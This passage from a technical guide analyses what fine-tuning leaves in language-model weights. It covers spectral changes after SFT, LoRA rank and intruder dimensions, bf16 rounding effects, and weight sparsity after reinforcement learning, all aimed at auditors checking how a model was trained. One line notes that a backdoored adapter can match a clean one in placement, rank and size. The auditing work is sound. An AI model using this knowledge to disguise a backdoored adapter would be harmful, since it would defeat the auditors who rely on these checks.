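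The factor of about 0.90 in the two Qwen2.5-Math instruct models is a real change. He and Cao interpret such scaling as a kind of temperature control. If queries and keys both shrink to 0.9 of their original size, attention scores shrink to 0.81 of their original size, and the model spreads its attention more evenly. Weight decay would also shrink the weights, but in the earlier example, shrinking them by almost 10 percent took 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, which is a lot for instruction tuning. Qwen's developers may also have started from a checkpoint other than the released base.

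The output projections of the reasoning models are harder to explain. He and Cao suggest that the larger scale of these projections makes a model less likely to end its answer, which encourages long chains of reasoning. All four models come from DeepSeek, so the pattern could equally reflect one developer's process. The change is also surprisingly large. A ratio of 1.4 requires an ε of at least 0.4. A typical weight of 0.02 would have to move 0.008 away from zero, which takes 800 full steps of 0.00001 in the same direction, and nearly all the other weights in the matrix would have to grow in proportion. Ordinary gradients are unlikely to produce that, and the value projections did not shrink to compensate. An auditor can check the claim without computing singular values, because multiplying them all by 1.4 would also multiply the matrix's Frobenius norm by 1.4.

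He and Cao also tested whether the tuned models' new skills depend on their singular values. They replaced these values with the base model's, multiplied by a rounded scaling factor. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's score went from 85.1 to 85.6 percent on GSM8K but fell from 30.4 to 26.0 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Borodin and colleagues transplanted base singular values into their continued-pretraining models and saw no change in quality. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) proposes that models generalize worse after SFT because key singular directions shift, not because singular values collapse.

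In the second account, fine-tuning mainly changes the top of the spectrum. Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on Commonsense170K, a set of commonsense-reasoning questions, and plotted the singular values of matrices from randomly chosen layers. The largest values grew while the rest hardly changed. The leading singular vectors became nearly orthogonal to the base model's vectors at the same positions, while the lower ones stayed closely aligned.

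Growth in a few top values would barely change He and Cao's averages, but it would show up in their standard deviations. Suppose the ten largest of the 3,686 values they averaged in a Llama-3.1-8B matrix grew by 20 percent. The mean ratio would rise by only 0.0005, but the standard deviation would be about 0.01. They report a standard deviation of 0.0003 for the MLP matrices of the instruct version. If that figure describes individual ratios and not layer averages, the top values can't have grown much in this model. The reported figure for the query projections of DeepSeek's Llama version is 0.018, which is large enough to allow such growth. The top values may therefore grow under some recipes and not under others.

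In the third account, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning by measuring principal angles and spectrum drift, mainly in models derived from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. SFT rotated the leading subspaces substantially more and caused pronounced spectrum drift, while reinforcement learning left the subspaces and spectrum nearly unchanged. They conclude that SFT distorts the spectrum.

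The SFT and reinforcement learning versions of the 14B model performed about equally well in mathematics, but their deltas may have differed in size. A larger delta can cause more rotation and drift, so the comparison doesn't show that SFT disturbs the spectrum more than reinforcement learning does for a delta of the same size. Dividing the drift by ε would help separate the effect of the delta's size from that of the training method.

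| Account | Fine-tuned models | What the researchers measured | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Cao | Instruct and reasoning versions of four base models | Ratios of singular values, averaged over the largest 90% | One factor for nearly all values |
| Si and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions | Plots of values and vectors in selected matrices | Growth at the top, new leading vectors |
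| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues | SFT and reinforcement learning versions of Qwen models | Angles of leading subspaces, total drift | More rotation and drift after SFT |

Some of the disagreement is only about how to describe the same change. If every singular value shrinks by 10%, He and Cao's method shows a preserved distribution, but the drift measure gives 0.10, which is larger than the entire ε of most instruct models in Wang's comparison.

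### What any small change would do

He and Cao make a second claim, about the singular vectors. Each matrix has output-side vectors u and input-side vectors v, and they report that post-training rotates both sets in nearly the same way. They express the whole change as

$$W_{\text{tuned}}\approx(UQ)(\alpha\Sigma)(VQ)^{\top}$$

where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the base matrix, α is the scaling factor, and Q is a single rotation for both sides. They regard this as a basic law of how parameters change in post-training. First-order perturbation theory, which estimates how a small change affects a matrix's singular values and vectors, predicts matching rotations for almost any small delta.

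Let

$$e_{ij}=u_i^{\top}\,\Delta W\,v_j$$

be the delta's entries in the coordinates of the base matrix's singular vectors. To first order, the singular value σᵢ changes by eᵢᵢ, and the entries with i ≠ j only turn the vectors. A 4,096 × 4,096 delta has 16.8 million entries, of which just 4,096 affect the singular values. It is therefore unsurprising that the values stay nearly the same and the vectors absorb most of the change. A random delta would have the same effect.

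Now let a be the amount by which uⱼ turns toward uᵢ, and b the amount by which vⱼ turns toward vᵢ. For small changes,

$$a+b=\frac{e_{ij}+e_{ji}}{\sigma_j-\sigma_i},\qquad a-b=\frac{e_{ij}-e_{ji}}{\sigma_j+\sigma_i}$$

The sum a + b measures the rotation that the two sides share, and it grows as the gap between the singular values shrinks. The difference a − b measures the mismatch, which depends on the sum of the values and stays small. With eᵢⱼ = 0.0003 and eⱼᵢ = −0.0001, the formulas give:

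| σⱼ and σᵢ | Rotation of u (a) | Rotation of v (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 and 1.00 | 0.00017 | 0.00003 |
| 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.0099 |

The left and right singular vectors rotate by tiny but different amounts when the singular values are far apart, and by much larger, almost equal amounts when the values are close.

Most singular values of a large matrix are close to their neighbors. If the base matrix in the running example has independent Gaussian entries, its 4,096 singular values lie between 0 and about 2.56, with an average gap of about 0.0006. The entries eᵢⱼ of a random delta are typically about 0.0003, so neighboring singular vectors mix strongly. These rotations are too large for a first-order estimate, but the conclusion holds even when two singular values are equal. The left and right singular vectors can turn by any angle, while the mismatch between them stays at roughly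 eᵢⱼ divided by the singular value. Pure noise with an ε of 0.015 would therefore also produce large, matching rotations across most of the spectrum.

He and Cao compared their results with the pair Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, not with random changes of the same size. The match was much weaker in this pair, which they treat as two separately pretrained models. Altaf, however, counts the Math model as a derivative of Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on far more data than an ordinary fine-tune. If so, the comparison is between small and large weight changes within one family, and the theory predicts a weaker match for the large ones.

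Their measure of mismatch is also easy to misread. They compute the rotation on each side, multiply one by the transpose of the other, subtract the identity matrix, and divide the Frobenius norm of the result by the dimension n. Unrelated rotations score about √(2/n), which is 0.036 at Qwen2.5-1.5B's width of 1,536, and no pair of rotations at that width can score above 0.051. A score near zero is therefore informative only when compared with 0.036.

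In another experiment, He and Cao restored the base model's singular vectors on one side only of the tuned models' attention matrices, and accuracy fell to zero on every benchmark. It largely recovered when they applied the other side's rotation to the restored vectors. This result follows from how the decomposition works, though He and Cao conclude from it that the shared rotation preserves the model's knowledge. Each left singular vector is paired with a right singular vector, and mixing vectors from two decompositions breaks the pairs. The signs can also mismatch, because flipping the signs of both vectors in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged. The same swap should ruin a base model with only a little noise added.

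A more decisive test would compare the entries eᵢⱼ and eⱼᵢ. If He and Cao's formula described the whole delta, they would be equal for every pair. The symmetric part of a random square delta holds only about half the energy, so a share well above half in real deltas would be evidence of a regularity that small changes don't produce by themselves.

The gap formula agrees with observations of which singular vectors change most. Borodin and colleagues found that during continued pretraining, the vectors that changed most were at peaks of the spectrum, where many singular values are close together. In He and Cao's study, the vectors with the largest singular values, which usually have wide gaps between them, rotated least.

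In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning largely preserves the leading singular vectors. They examined Biderman and colleagues' full fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and versions of the encoder model RoBERTa fine-tuned on six classification tasks. For each of the ten leading singular vectors in a tuned matrix, they looked for the most similar singular vector anywhere in the base matrix. After full fine-tuning, nearly all had a close match with a similar singular value.

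Shuttleworth and colleagues' result conflicts with that of Si and colleagues, who found that the leading singular vectors before and after fine-tuning were nearly orthogonal. Changes in the order of the vectors probably don't explain this. Si and colleagues compared vectors by position, so two vectors would seem to change completely if their singular values traded places, but such swaps should be more common in the middle of the spectrum, where the values are closer together and the paper reports high similarity. The model may instead have been trained with LoRA, which can introduce new leading vectors, called intruder dimensions. The paper says it analyzes full fine-tuning, but it lists training settings for LLaMA3-8B only for LoRA and similar methods. An unusually high learning rate could also produce new leading vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues' result is more likely to hold for an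 ordinary full fine-tune because it covers more models and fits the theory.

### Spectral features as a baseline

The delta from a full AdamW fine-tune should have a stable rank well below that of a random matrix of the same shape, and its singular values should have a long tail with no sharp cutoff. If they drop almost to zero after the first 16, the delta probably came from LoRA or from later compression. The base matrix's leading singular vectors should also have close matches in the tuned matrix wherever there are clear gaps between their singular values. Neither feature proves that the training was good. Altaf's scrambled-text runs show that a useless fine-tune can have a highly concentrated delta, and adding light random noise to the base matrix would also leave its leading vectors in place.

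No singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of the delta. This bound holds for any pair of matrices, so a violation means the comparison script has an error, such as pairing the wrong matrices in one of its steps.

The exact stable rank, the overall scaling factor, growth in the top values and the amount of drift all depend on the training recipe, so to judge them an auditor needs reference fine-tunes of the same base model with a similar learning rate, number of steps and weight decay. Altaf's code runs show that matching the number of tokens isn't enough, because longer documents mean fewer steps. The enlarged output projection is a poor criterion for now. A reasoning model without it may come from a developer other than DeepSeek, and an auditor who finds it should check the matrix norms before drawing conclusions about how the model was trained.

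## What LoRA leaves in the weights

A full fine-tune spreads its change to a matrix over hundreds of directions. LoRA can't, because the developer caps the number of directions before training. An auditor who has the right base model can therefore usually recognize LoRA easily, although rounding blurs the evidence and some LoRA variants remove part of it.

### The algebra of an adapter

Written as a sum of rank-one terms, LoRA's weight delta is

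$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA=\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}b_k a_k^{\top}$$

where b_k is the kth column of B and a_kᵀ is the kth row of A. Its rank is therefore at most r. With r = 16, a 4,096 × 4,096 delta has at most 16 nonzero singular values, and the other 4,080 are exactly zero. Any input perpendicular to all 16 rows of A gives the same output as before.

Modules without an adapter don't change. If a developer applies LoRA to the four attention projections in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 128 of the model's 291 tensors change and 163 don't. If the developer also applies it to the MLP projections, only 67 stay unchanged: the embeddings, the output head and the normalization gains. Unchanged gains are weak evidence of LoRA, since rounding can also hide small changes to them in a full fine-tune. Unchanged projections or an unchanged output head are better evidence, though a developer can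 also freeze these when training without LoRA.

B starts at zero and A starts with random values, so training begins exactly at the base model. For plain gradient descent, Shuttleworth and colleagues derive the first step of each method. If G is the gradient for the whole matrix and A₀ is the initial A, the steps are

$$\Delta W_{\text{full}}=-\eta\,G,\qquad \Delta W_{\text{LoRA}}=-\eta\Big(\frac{\alpha}{r}\Big)^2 G\,A_0^{\top}A_0$$

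The factor A₀ᵀA₀ removes every part of the gradient outside the r input directions that A₀ happened to contain. A doesn't change in this step because its gradient is multiplied by B, which is still zero. In later steps, training also changes A and can turn those directions toward more useful ones.

The size of the delta doesn't reveal whether the developer used LoRA. Developers often train adapters at a learning rate of about 0.0002, some 20 times a common rate for full fine-tuning. After 1,000 partly cancelling Adam steps, the entries of B would be about 0.0063. If the entries of A are about 0.01 and α/r is 2, each entry of a rank-16 delta is typically

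$$2\times\sqrt{16}\times 0.0063\times 0.01\approx 0.0005$$

This is close to the 0.0003 of the running example, which corresponds to 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001.

### Merging and rounding

A separate adapter file shows the rank r directly. If the developer merges the adapter into the base weights and saves the result in bf16, rounding erases the smallest changes and slightly shifts the others. These errors have no low-rank structure, so the stored delta has full rank.

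Take the rank-16 delta from the running example, whose 16 singular values are all 0.307, and assume Gaussian base weights. Averaged over these weights, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.000033, so its largest singular value is about

$$2\sqrt{4096}\times 0.000033\approx 0.0042$$

The stored delta therefore has 16 singular values near 0.307, followed by a 70-fold drop to much smaller values. Because these are not zero, the delta's ordinary rank is 4,096, but an auditor can still read the LoRA rank from a plot of the singular values.

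Smaller updates survive less well. The table repeats the calculation for weaker versions of the same adapter, assuming that the entries of the delta are Gaussian too:

| RMS change per weight | Relative norm ε before rounding | Weights unchanged in the file | Norm of stored delta, relative to trained delta | Cosine of stored and trained delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.015 | 12% | 101% | 0.99 |
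| 0.00003 | 0.0015 | 68% | 94% | 0.74 |
| 0.000003 | 0.00015 | 96% | 34% | 0.25 |

The squared cosine is the share of the stored delta's energy that lies along the trained update, and in the last row it is only about 6 percent. Even then, the 16 trained directions would have singular values of about 0.00027, twice the largest singular value of the rounding noise. In a real adapter the directions differ in strength, so the weaker ones would be indistinguishable from the noise and the LoRA rank would look lower than it was.

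Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) describe a real update of this size in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*. They fine-tuned Nemotron-3.5, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model, to make fewer mistakes in long coding tasks, and deliberately kept the adapter small. Its norm was 0.123, compared with about 1,354 for the weights it modified, which gives an ε of 0.00009. After merging in bf16, only 2.6 percent of those weights had changed. The stored delta's norm was 34 percent of the trained update's, and the cosine between the two was 0.26.

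For an update of that size, the Gaussian calculation gives 2.1 percent changed weights, 27 percent of the norm and a cosine of 0.20, so rounding can explain most of the mismatch. Sandha and colleagues also trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on the same data, and merging it gave the same 34 percent and 0.26. The low cosine was therefore not caused by the released model's unusual training method, which rounds the merged weights at every step. The share of the norm that survived grew with the update, from 7 percent at step 5 to 38 percent at step 158. An adapter like the one in the running example is about 160 times as large relative to its base, so it shouldn't be expected to have a cosine of 0.26.

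The two merged models looked almost identical by these measures but performed differently. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the ordinary adapter scored 63.5 after merging, compared with 63.3 for the base model in the same setup. The model trained with rounding scored 69.1. Only its training had optimized the changes that rounding would preserve.

Coarser formats erase more of an update. When the researchers merged the released model's adapter into NVIDIA's compressed version of Nemotron-3.5, 93 percent of the update's norm disappeared, and the modules stored in 4 bits didn't change. An unchanged module in a compressed checkpoint may therefore have had an adapter. Rounding can also affect a model's output when the update is larger. *Sol-H3* (2026) reports that merging a LoRA into a video model in bf16 changed the model's first prediction by 35 percent relative to running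 the adapter separately, compared with 6 percent when the merged weights stayed in 32-bit.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can also leave a trace in the tuned matrix itself, in the form of intruder dimensions. Shuttleworth and colleagues find them with the same matching that they applied to full fine-tunes. One of the ten leading singular vectors y_j of the tuned matrix counts as an intruder if even its best match among the base vectors x_i is poor:

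$$\max_i |\cos(y_j,x_i)|<\tau$$

The threshold τ is often 0.5. The count for a model is the sum over its matrices.

In a high-dimensional space, a vector can be nearly perpendicular to every vector in a complete set of perpendicular directions. Its best match in n dimensions must have a cosine of at least 1/√n, which is 0.71 in two dimensions but only 0.016 for a width of 4,096. At that width, a random vector's best match has a cosine of about 0.06.

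The researchers compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in the RoBERTa and Llama 2 models described earlier, and in LLaMA-7B models trained to follow instructions. With LoRA, Llama 2 had intruders at ranks up to at least 256, and RoBERTa consistently had them at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tunes had almost none among their ten leading singular vectors. But when the researchers counted intruders across all the singular vectors of a Llama 2 code model, LoRA and full fine-tuning looked very similar.

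A very high-rank adapter for mathematics (r = 2,048) had no intruders, and its results closely resembled those of full fine-tuning. But the effect of rank depends on α. A rank-768 update to RoBERTa had an effective rank above 100 with α = 2r but consistently below 50 with α fixed at 8, compared with above 400 for full fine-tuning. With α fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had intruders.

This concentration arises partly because LoRA multiplies two trained matrices. If B and A are each three times as strong along one direction as along another, and the directions line up, their product is nine times as strong along the first as along the second. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by giving A equal singular values and training only B, which sharply reduced the number of leading intruder dimensions.

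Higher learning rates also produced more intruders, and so did larger datasets, up to a point. The random seed made almost no difference. However, the number of intruders does not fully measure their effect on a matrix. *VeFA* (2025) examined the query and value projections of RoBERTa-large and found that a layer with a moderate number of intruders could still have a large amount of update energy in them.

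Intruders can harm a model's earlier abilities. In a rank-256 adapter for mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 percent of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting caused by fine-tuning, measured by the model's loss on text like its pretraining data, and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 percent. In RoBERTa, shrinking a neighboring base vector instead of an intruder made forgetting worse. An intruder can therefore be a sign that fine-tuning was too strong, without suggesting bad intent.

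### When an intruder appears

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derive a formula for how strong an update must be to create an intruder. They begin by adding a single direction of strength θ to the base matrix:

$$W_{\text{tuned}}=W+\theta\,uv^{\top}$$

where u and v are random vectors of length 1. While θ is small, the leading singular vectors of the tuned matrix are still mixtures of the base matrix's leading vectors. Above a critical strength, a new singular value emerges above all the old ones, and its vector points partly along u.

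The critical strength depends on how crowded the top of the base spectrum is. For a matrix with p singular values σᵢ, Xie and Alanwar compute

$$\varphi(z)=\frac1p\sum_i\frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2},\qquad D(z)=\varphi(z)\Big[c\,\varphi(z)+\frac{1-c}{z}\Big]$$

where c is the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer side. A new singular value appears at z if D(z) = 1/θ². Above the largest base singular value, D decreases steadily toward zero. If θ is small, 1/θ² is larger than D anywhere in that region, so the equation has no solution. The smallest θ that gives a solution is

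$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D(z_0)}}$$

Here z₀ must be slightly above the largest singular value, because D becomes infinite at that value. When the researchers varied the margin between them from 0.01 to 3 percent, the threshold typically changed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in most base models.

The last step compares the threshold with the strongest direction of the adapter:

$$s^*=\frac{\bar\theta}{(\alpha/r)\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

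If s* is 2, someone would have to double the adapter's strength to produce an intruder. If s* is below 1, the adapter should already have one.

For the running example, the Gaussian base matrix has a largest singular value of 2.56, and the threshold is about half that, 1.28. Three deltas of exactly the same size give very different results:

| Delta with ε = 0.015 | Largest singular value | s* |
|---|---|---|
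| One direction | 1.23 | 1.04 |
| 16 equal directions | 0.307 | 4.2 |
| Random, full rank | 0.038 | 33 |

The rank-one update is almost at the threshold, while the random one would have to be 33 times as large to reach it. This is also why full fine-tuning rarely creates intruders. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest new direction typically reached less than 1 percent of the threshold. They found intruders in 0.5 percent of the Qwen matrices and in none of the Llama ones.

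To test the formula, they trained 18 LoRA adapters on seven base models, mostly on mathematics, with ranks of 16 and 256 and α = 2r. They multiplied each adapter by 25 different factors and recorded the smallest factor that gave an intruder in each weight matrix, which the paper calls a layer. The formula came within a factor of two of the recorded value for 82 percent of the 9,840 results.

The 82 percent is no better than the 83 percent scored by guessing the adapter's median threshold for every matrix, which works well because thresholds within an adapter tend to be similar. But that guess requires measuring the thresholds first, and unlike the formula, it can't show which matrices are most at risk. For adapters at their actual strength, the formula separated matrices with and without intruders with a mean AUC of 0.89. If one picks a matrix of each kind at random, the formula gives the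 one with an intruder the higher risk about 89 percent of the time.

Real intruders also appeared earlier than predicted, typically at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower. Trained adapters aren't randomly positioned relative to the base matrix, and each has several directions that could cross the threshold. Averaging the results from two definitions of the top of the spectrum raised the share within a factor of two to 98 percent. The researchers chose this average after seeing their own results, but it did just as well on six adapters that other people had trained.

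The share of matrices with intruders varied enormously between base models. At rank 256 and the same learning rate of 0.0002, it was 0 percent in OLMo-2-7B, 8 to 17 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 91 percent in Mistral-7B. A checkpoint without intruders can therefore still be an ordinary LoRA. The learning rate matters just as much, as further rank-256 runs on Mistral-7B show:

| Learning rate | Matrices with intruders |
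|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 91% |
| 0.0004 | 93% |
| 0.0008 | 100% |

In Mistral, intruders became more common as the rank increased, from 49 percent of matrices at rank 8 to 91 percent at rank 256. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw the opposite trend. For RoBERTa, they kept α times the learning rate constant, so with α = 2r, the learning rate halved whenever the rank doubled. Xie and Alanwar kept the learning rate fixed, which probably explains much of the difference.

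Counting intruders is a poor way to identify LoRA because it requires the base model, and anyone who has the base model can instead subtract it and look for a sharp drop in the delta's spectrum. The count is more useful for judging whether a fine-tune was strong enough that it may have damaged other abilities.

### Which layers LoRA changes

LoRA limits the rank of each weight delta but not its size, and studies disagree about how that size varies across layers. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-16 adapter on 1,000 book excerpts to make Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct again recite books it had memorized. They reconstructed all 560 weight deltas and divided the change in each weight by the weight's original value. The largest relative changes were concentrated in the earliest layers, where the share of weights with large changes was about seven times as high in attention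 as in the MLP.

About 14 percent of all weights changed by more than 1 percent, and about 0.15 percent more than doubled or changed by an equivalent amount. Ma and colleagues take these figures as evidence that sparse, highly localized updates were enough. But an evenly spread update would give almost the same numbers. If the base weights and changes are independent and Gaussian, the share of weights whose relative change exceeds t is

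$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\varepsilon}{t}$$

With ε = 0.0024, this share is 15 percent for t = 0.01 and 0.15 percent for t = 1. The few very large ratios would belong to weights that were close to zero. The comparison between layers is better evidence of localization. At high cutoffs the share is nearly proportional to ε, so a sevenfold difference in the share suggests a roughly sevenfold difference in relative norm.

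Other adapters have different profiles. *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) found that LoRA on LLaMA-2 13B and 70B mostly changed the early and late layers, though in the 70B model's key projections only the uppermost layers changed much. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), the profile followed the task. The adapters were trained on tasks that depended on a signal at a particular layer, and the MLP updates generally peaked in that layer and the attention updates in the next one.

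In *NormTune*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long worked solutions to difficult problems and adding up the absolute weight changes in each layer. Rank-256 LoRA changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in the early layers. Their rank-8 runs on commonsense questions and report summaries showed no such shortfall in the early layers.

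Part of the overall gap comes from the learning rate, which was 0.00001 for both methods, a normal value for full fine-tuning but a low one for LoRA. A tenfold increase would probably have enlarged the LoRA delta, though in their tests it lowered average accuracy from 55.2 to 49.7 percent. With both methods, the most changed layer changed about six times as much as the least changed one. That ratio is higher than the roughly 2.5 in Wang's instruct models, but Li, Hu and colleagues did not divide by the size of the base weights, so some of the variation they found may come from the base model.

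An auditor therefore can't assume that LoRA generally changes early layers more than late ones, or the reverse. Changes of exactly zero in some module types are a much more specific sign of LoRA than any trend with depth, but they only show where the developer placed the adapters. A backdoored adapter can have the same placement, rank and size as a clean one.

### Variants and repeated merges

Several variants of LoRA change the delta in ways that can confuse a simple rank test. PiSSA starts B and A from the leading singular directions of the base matrix and freezes what remains. If B₀A₀ is the starting product, then

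$$\Delta W=BA-B_0A_0$$

which can have a rank of up to 2r. A PiSSA adapter of rank 16 can therefore look like an ordinary LoRA of rank 32. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' RoBERTa experiments it also produced many intruders, as one might expect from a method that directly modifies the leading directions.

DoRA trains the direction and magnitude of weight vectors separately. The tuned matrix is a low-rank modification of the base in which each column (or row, depending on the implementation) also has its own scaling factor. If D is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the column version gives

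$$\Delta W=W(D-I)+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAD$$

The first term usually has full rank. If the factors differ from 1 by about 1 percent, its largest singular value in the running example is about 0.026, a twelfth of the 0.307 from the low-rank part. The drop after the 16th singular value is then smaller than for plain LoRA but still easy to see. With factors further from 1, the drop could disappear, and an auditor would have to estimate and remove the scaling before seeing it.

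Another variant, rsLoRA, multiplies BA by α/√r instead of α/r. At rank 64, this makes the delta eight times as large for the same B and A. In Xie and Alanwar's rank-64 runs, rsLoRA raised the share of matrices with intruders from 66 to 96 percent in Mistral-7B and from 1 to 66 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. DoRA barely changed that share in either model. AdaLoRA gives different modules different ranks, so the cutoff can differ between matrices in the same checkpoint.

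Developers can also merge one adapter, train another on top and merge again. The ranks can add up, so six rank-16 adapters can leave a delta of rank 96. Shuttleworth and colleagues used this procedure to train RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, and each task added its own intruder dimensions. After enough merges, the low-rank pattern will no longer be obvious.

QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a base model compressed to 4 bits, can hide the low-rank pattern after a single merge. If the developer converts the compressed base back to bf16 and merges the adapter into it, subtracting the original base gives the LoRA update plus the compression error. This error has full rank, can be larger than the update, and also appears in compressed modules that never had an adapter. Subtracting a copy of the base that has gone through the same compression removes the error and reveals the low-rank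 update.

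## What RLHF and other reinforcement learning leave in the weights

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's weights much less than supervised fine-tuning does. In bf16 checkpoints, half or more of the weights are often identical before and after training. Researchers agree on this but disagree about whether training leaves those weights unchanged or changes them by amounts too small for bf16 to record.

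### How many weights stay the same

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models trained with seven algorithms to the checkpoints their training started from. With PPO, GRPO and PRIME, the model generates answers during training and receives rewards for them. DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO use a fixed set of judged answers, but the researchers count them as reinforcement learning too.

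The researchers report that between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with only 6 to 15 percent in three SFT stages. In a DPO model and a PRIME model, the share of unchanged weights was similar in every layer and module type, except that the normalization gains hardly changed. Rounding can explain the exception. At the learning rate of 0.0000005 used in the researchers' own DPO and PRIME runs, a gain just below 1 needs about 4,000 steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changes.

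The 68.5 to 96.0 percent range counts two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues object that bf16 values near zero are much closer together than this tolerance. A weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged, even though the difference is about 134 times the spacing between bf16 values at 0.000001. Above about 0.002, neighboring bf16 values differ by more than 0.00001, so the tolerance has no effect. For two bf16 files, the tolerance can make the unchanged share too high but never too low.

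An appendix by Mukherjee and colleagues shows how much this matters. It repeats the count with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which is close to exact equality:

| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
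| Mistral ORPO alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |

The tolerance hardly affects the GRPO model's figure but adds 28 percentage points to the PPO model's, so at least 28 percent of the PPO model's weights must be smaller than about 0.002. Mistral ORPO alpha appears only in the appendix, and its 53.2 percent is well below the stated minimum of 68.5. The paper also has a labeling error, because the main results list 86.5 percent for Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO, while the appendix lists it for a different SimPO model.

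Zhu and colleagues counted exact matches in a newer set of models. Between 36.3 and 91.7 percent of the weights were unchanged in 12 reinforcement learning models, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent in three SFT models. The table shows some of them:

| Starting checkpoint | Trained model | Method | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | GRPO | 53.8% |
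| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL v2 | Reinforcement++ | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | GRPO | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason RL | GRPO | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL | GRPO | 91.7% |

The stricter test doesn't explain all of the difference between the two studies, since Mukherjee and colleagues' models kept about 50 to 88 percent of their weights unchanged at near-exact equality. Longer training probably matters too. The two lowest figures, 36.3 and 38.4 percent, come from versions of NVIDIA's ProRL, a project that trained for more than 3,000 steps on a broad mixture of tasks. Three other models trained from the same starting checkpoint kept 45.5 to 53.8 percent of their weights unchanged.

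Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that the share of unchanged weights eventually levels off. In one PRIME run it settled near 80 percent, and in DeepSeek-R1-Zero it was still 86 percent after about 8,000 steps. If the share does level off, the ProRL figures show that the level must vary a great deal between models and training recipes.

### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three successive constraints, which they call gates.

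The first gate limits the size of each step. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own recent answers, and most algorithms also clip the update when a token's probability shifts too far. Both keep the new output distribution close to the old one. The usual measure of the distance between them is the KL divergence. For a small weight change Δ, written as one long vector,

$$\text{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta\le K\quad\Rightarrow\quad\|\Delta\|\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

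The Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to each combination of weight changes. K is the largest shift in the output that the algorithm allows, and μ is the weakest response among the directions in which the weights move. If some of those directions barely affect the output, μ is tiny and the limit on how far the weights can move is very loose. This limit doesn't require an explicit KL penalty, and adding one seems to make little difference. In a test by Mukherjee and colleagues, 69.8 percent of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8 percent without it.

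The second gate determines where the step goes. Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained model steers updates away from the directions to which its output is most sensitive, so the leading singular vectors and values barely change. Measuring that sensitivity directly took too much computation for models that write long solutions, so they used "principal weights" as a substitute. They found these by rebuilding each matrix from only its strongest singular directions and marking the positions with the largest entries.

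The third gate is bf16 rounding, which in their view only amplifies a preference for certain weights that already exists in the learning process.

Their main evidence for such a preference comes from five models trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. In one layer, they compared which positions had changed in each pair of models, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of positions changed in both models divided by the number changed in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.58 for the query projection, compared with 0.43 by chance, and 0.55 to 0.60 for the other projections, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. The changes also formed stripes, along rows in the query, key and value projections and along columns in the output projection. In a separate run, the stripes appeared early and stayed in the same places as more weights changed.

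They also tried to disrupt the pretrained model's structure without changing its function. In one layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated the value and output projections so that the rotations canceled. In another, they also reordered the attention heads. After training, the changed positions in these layers overlapped with those of an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance, while the overlap in untouched layers stayed high.

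### Learning or storage

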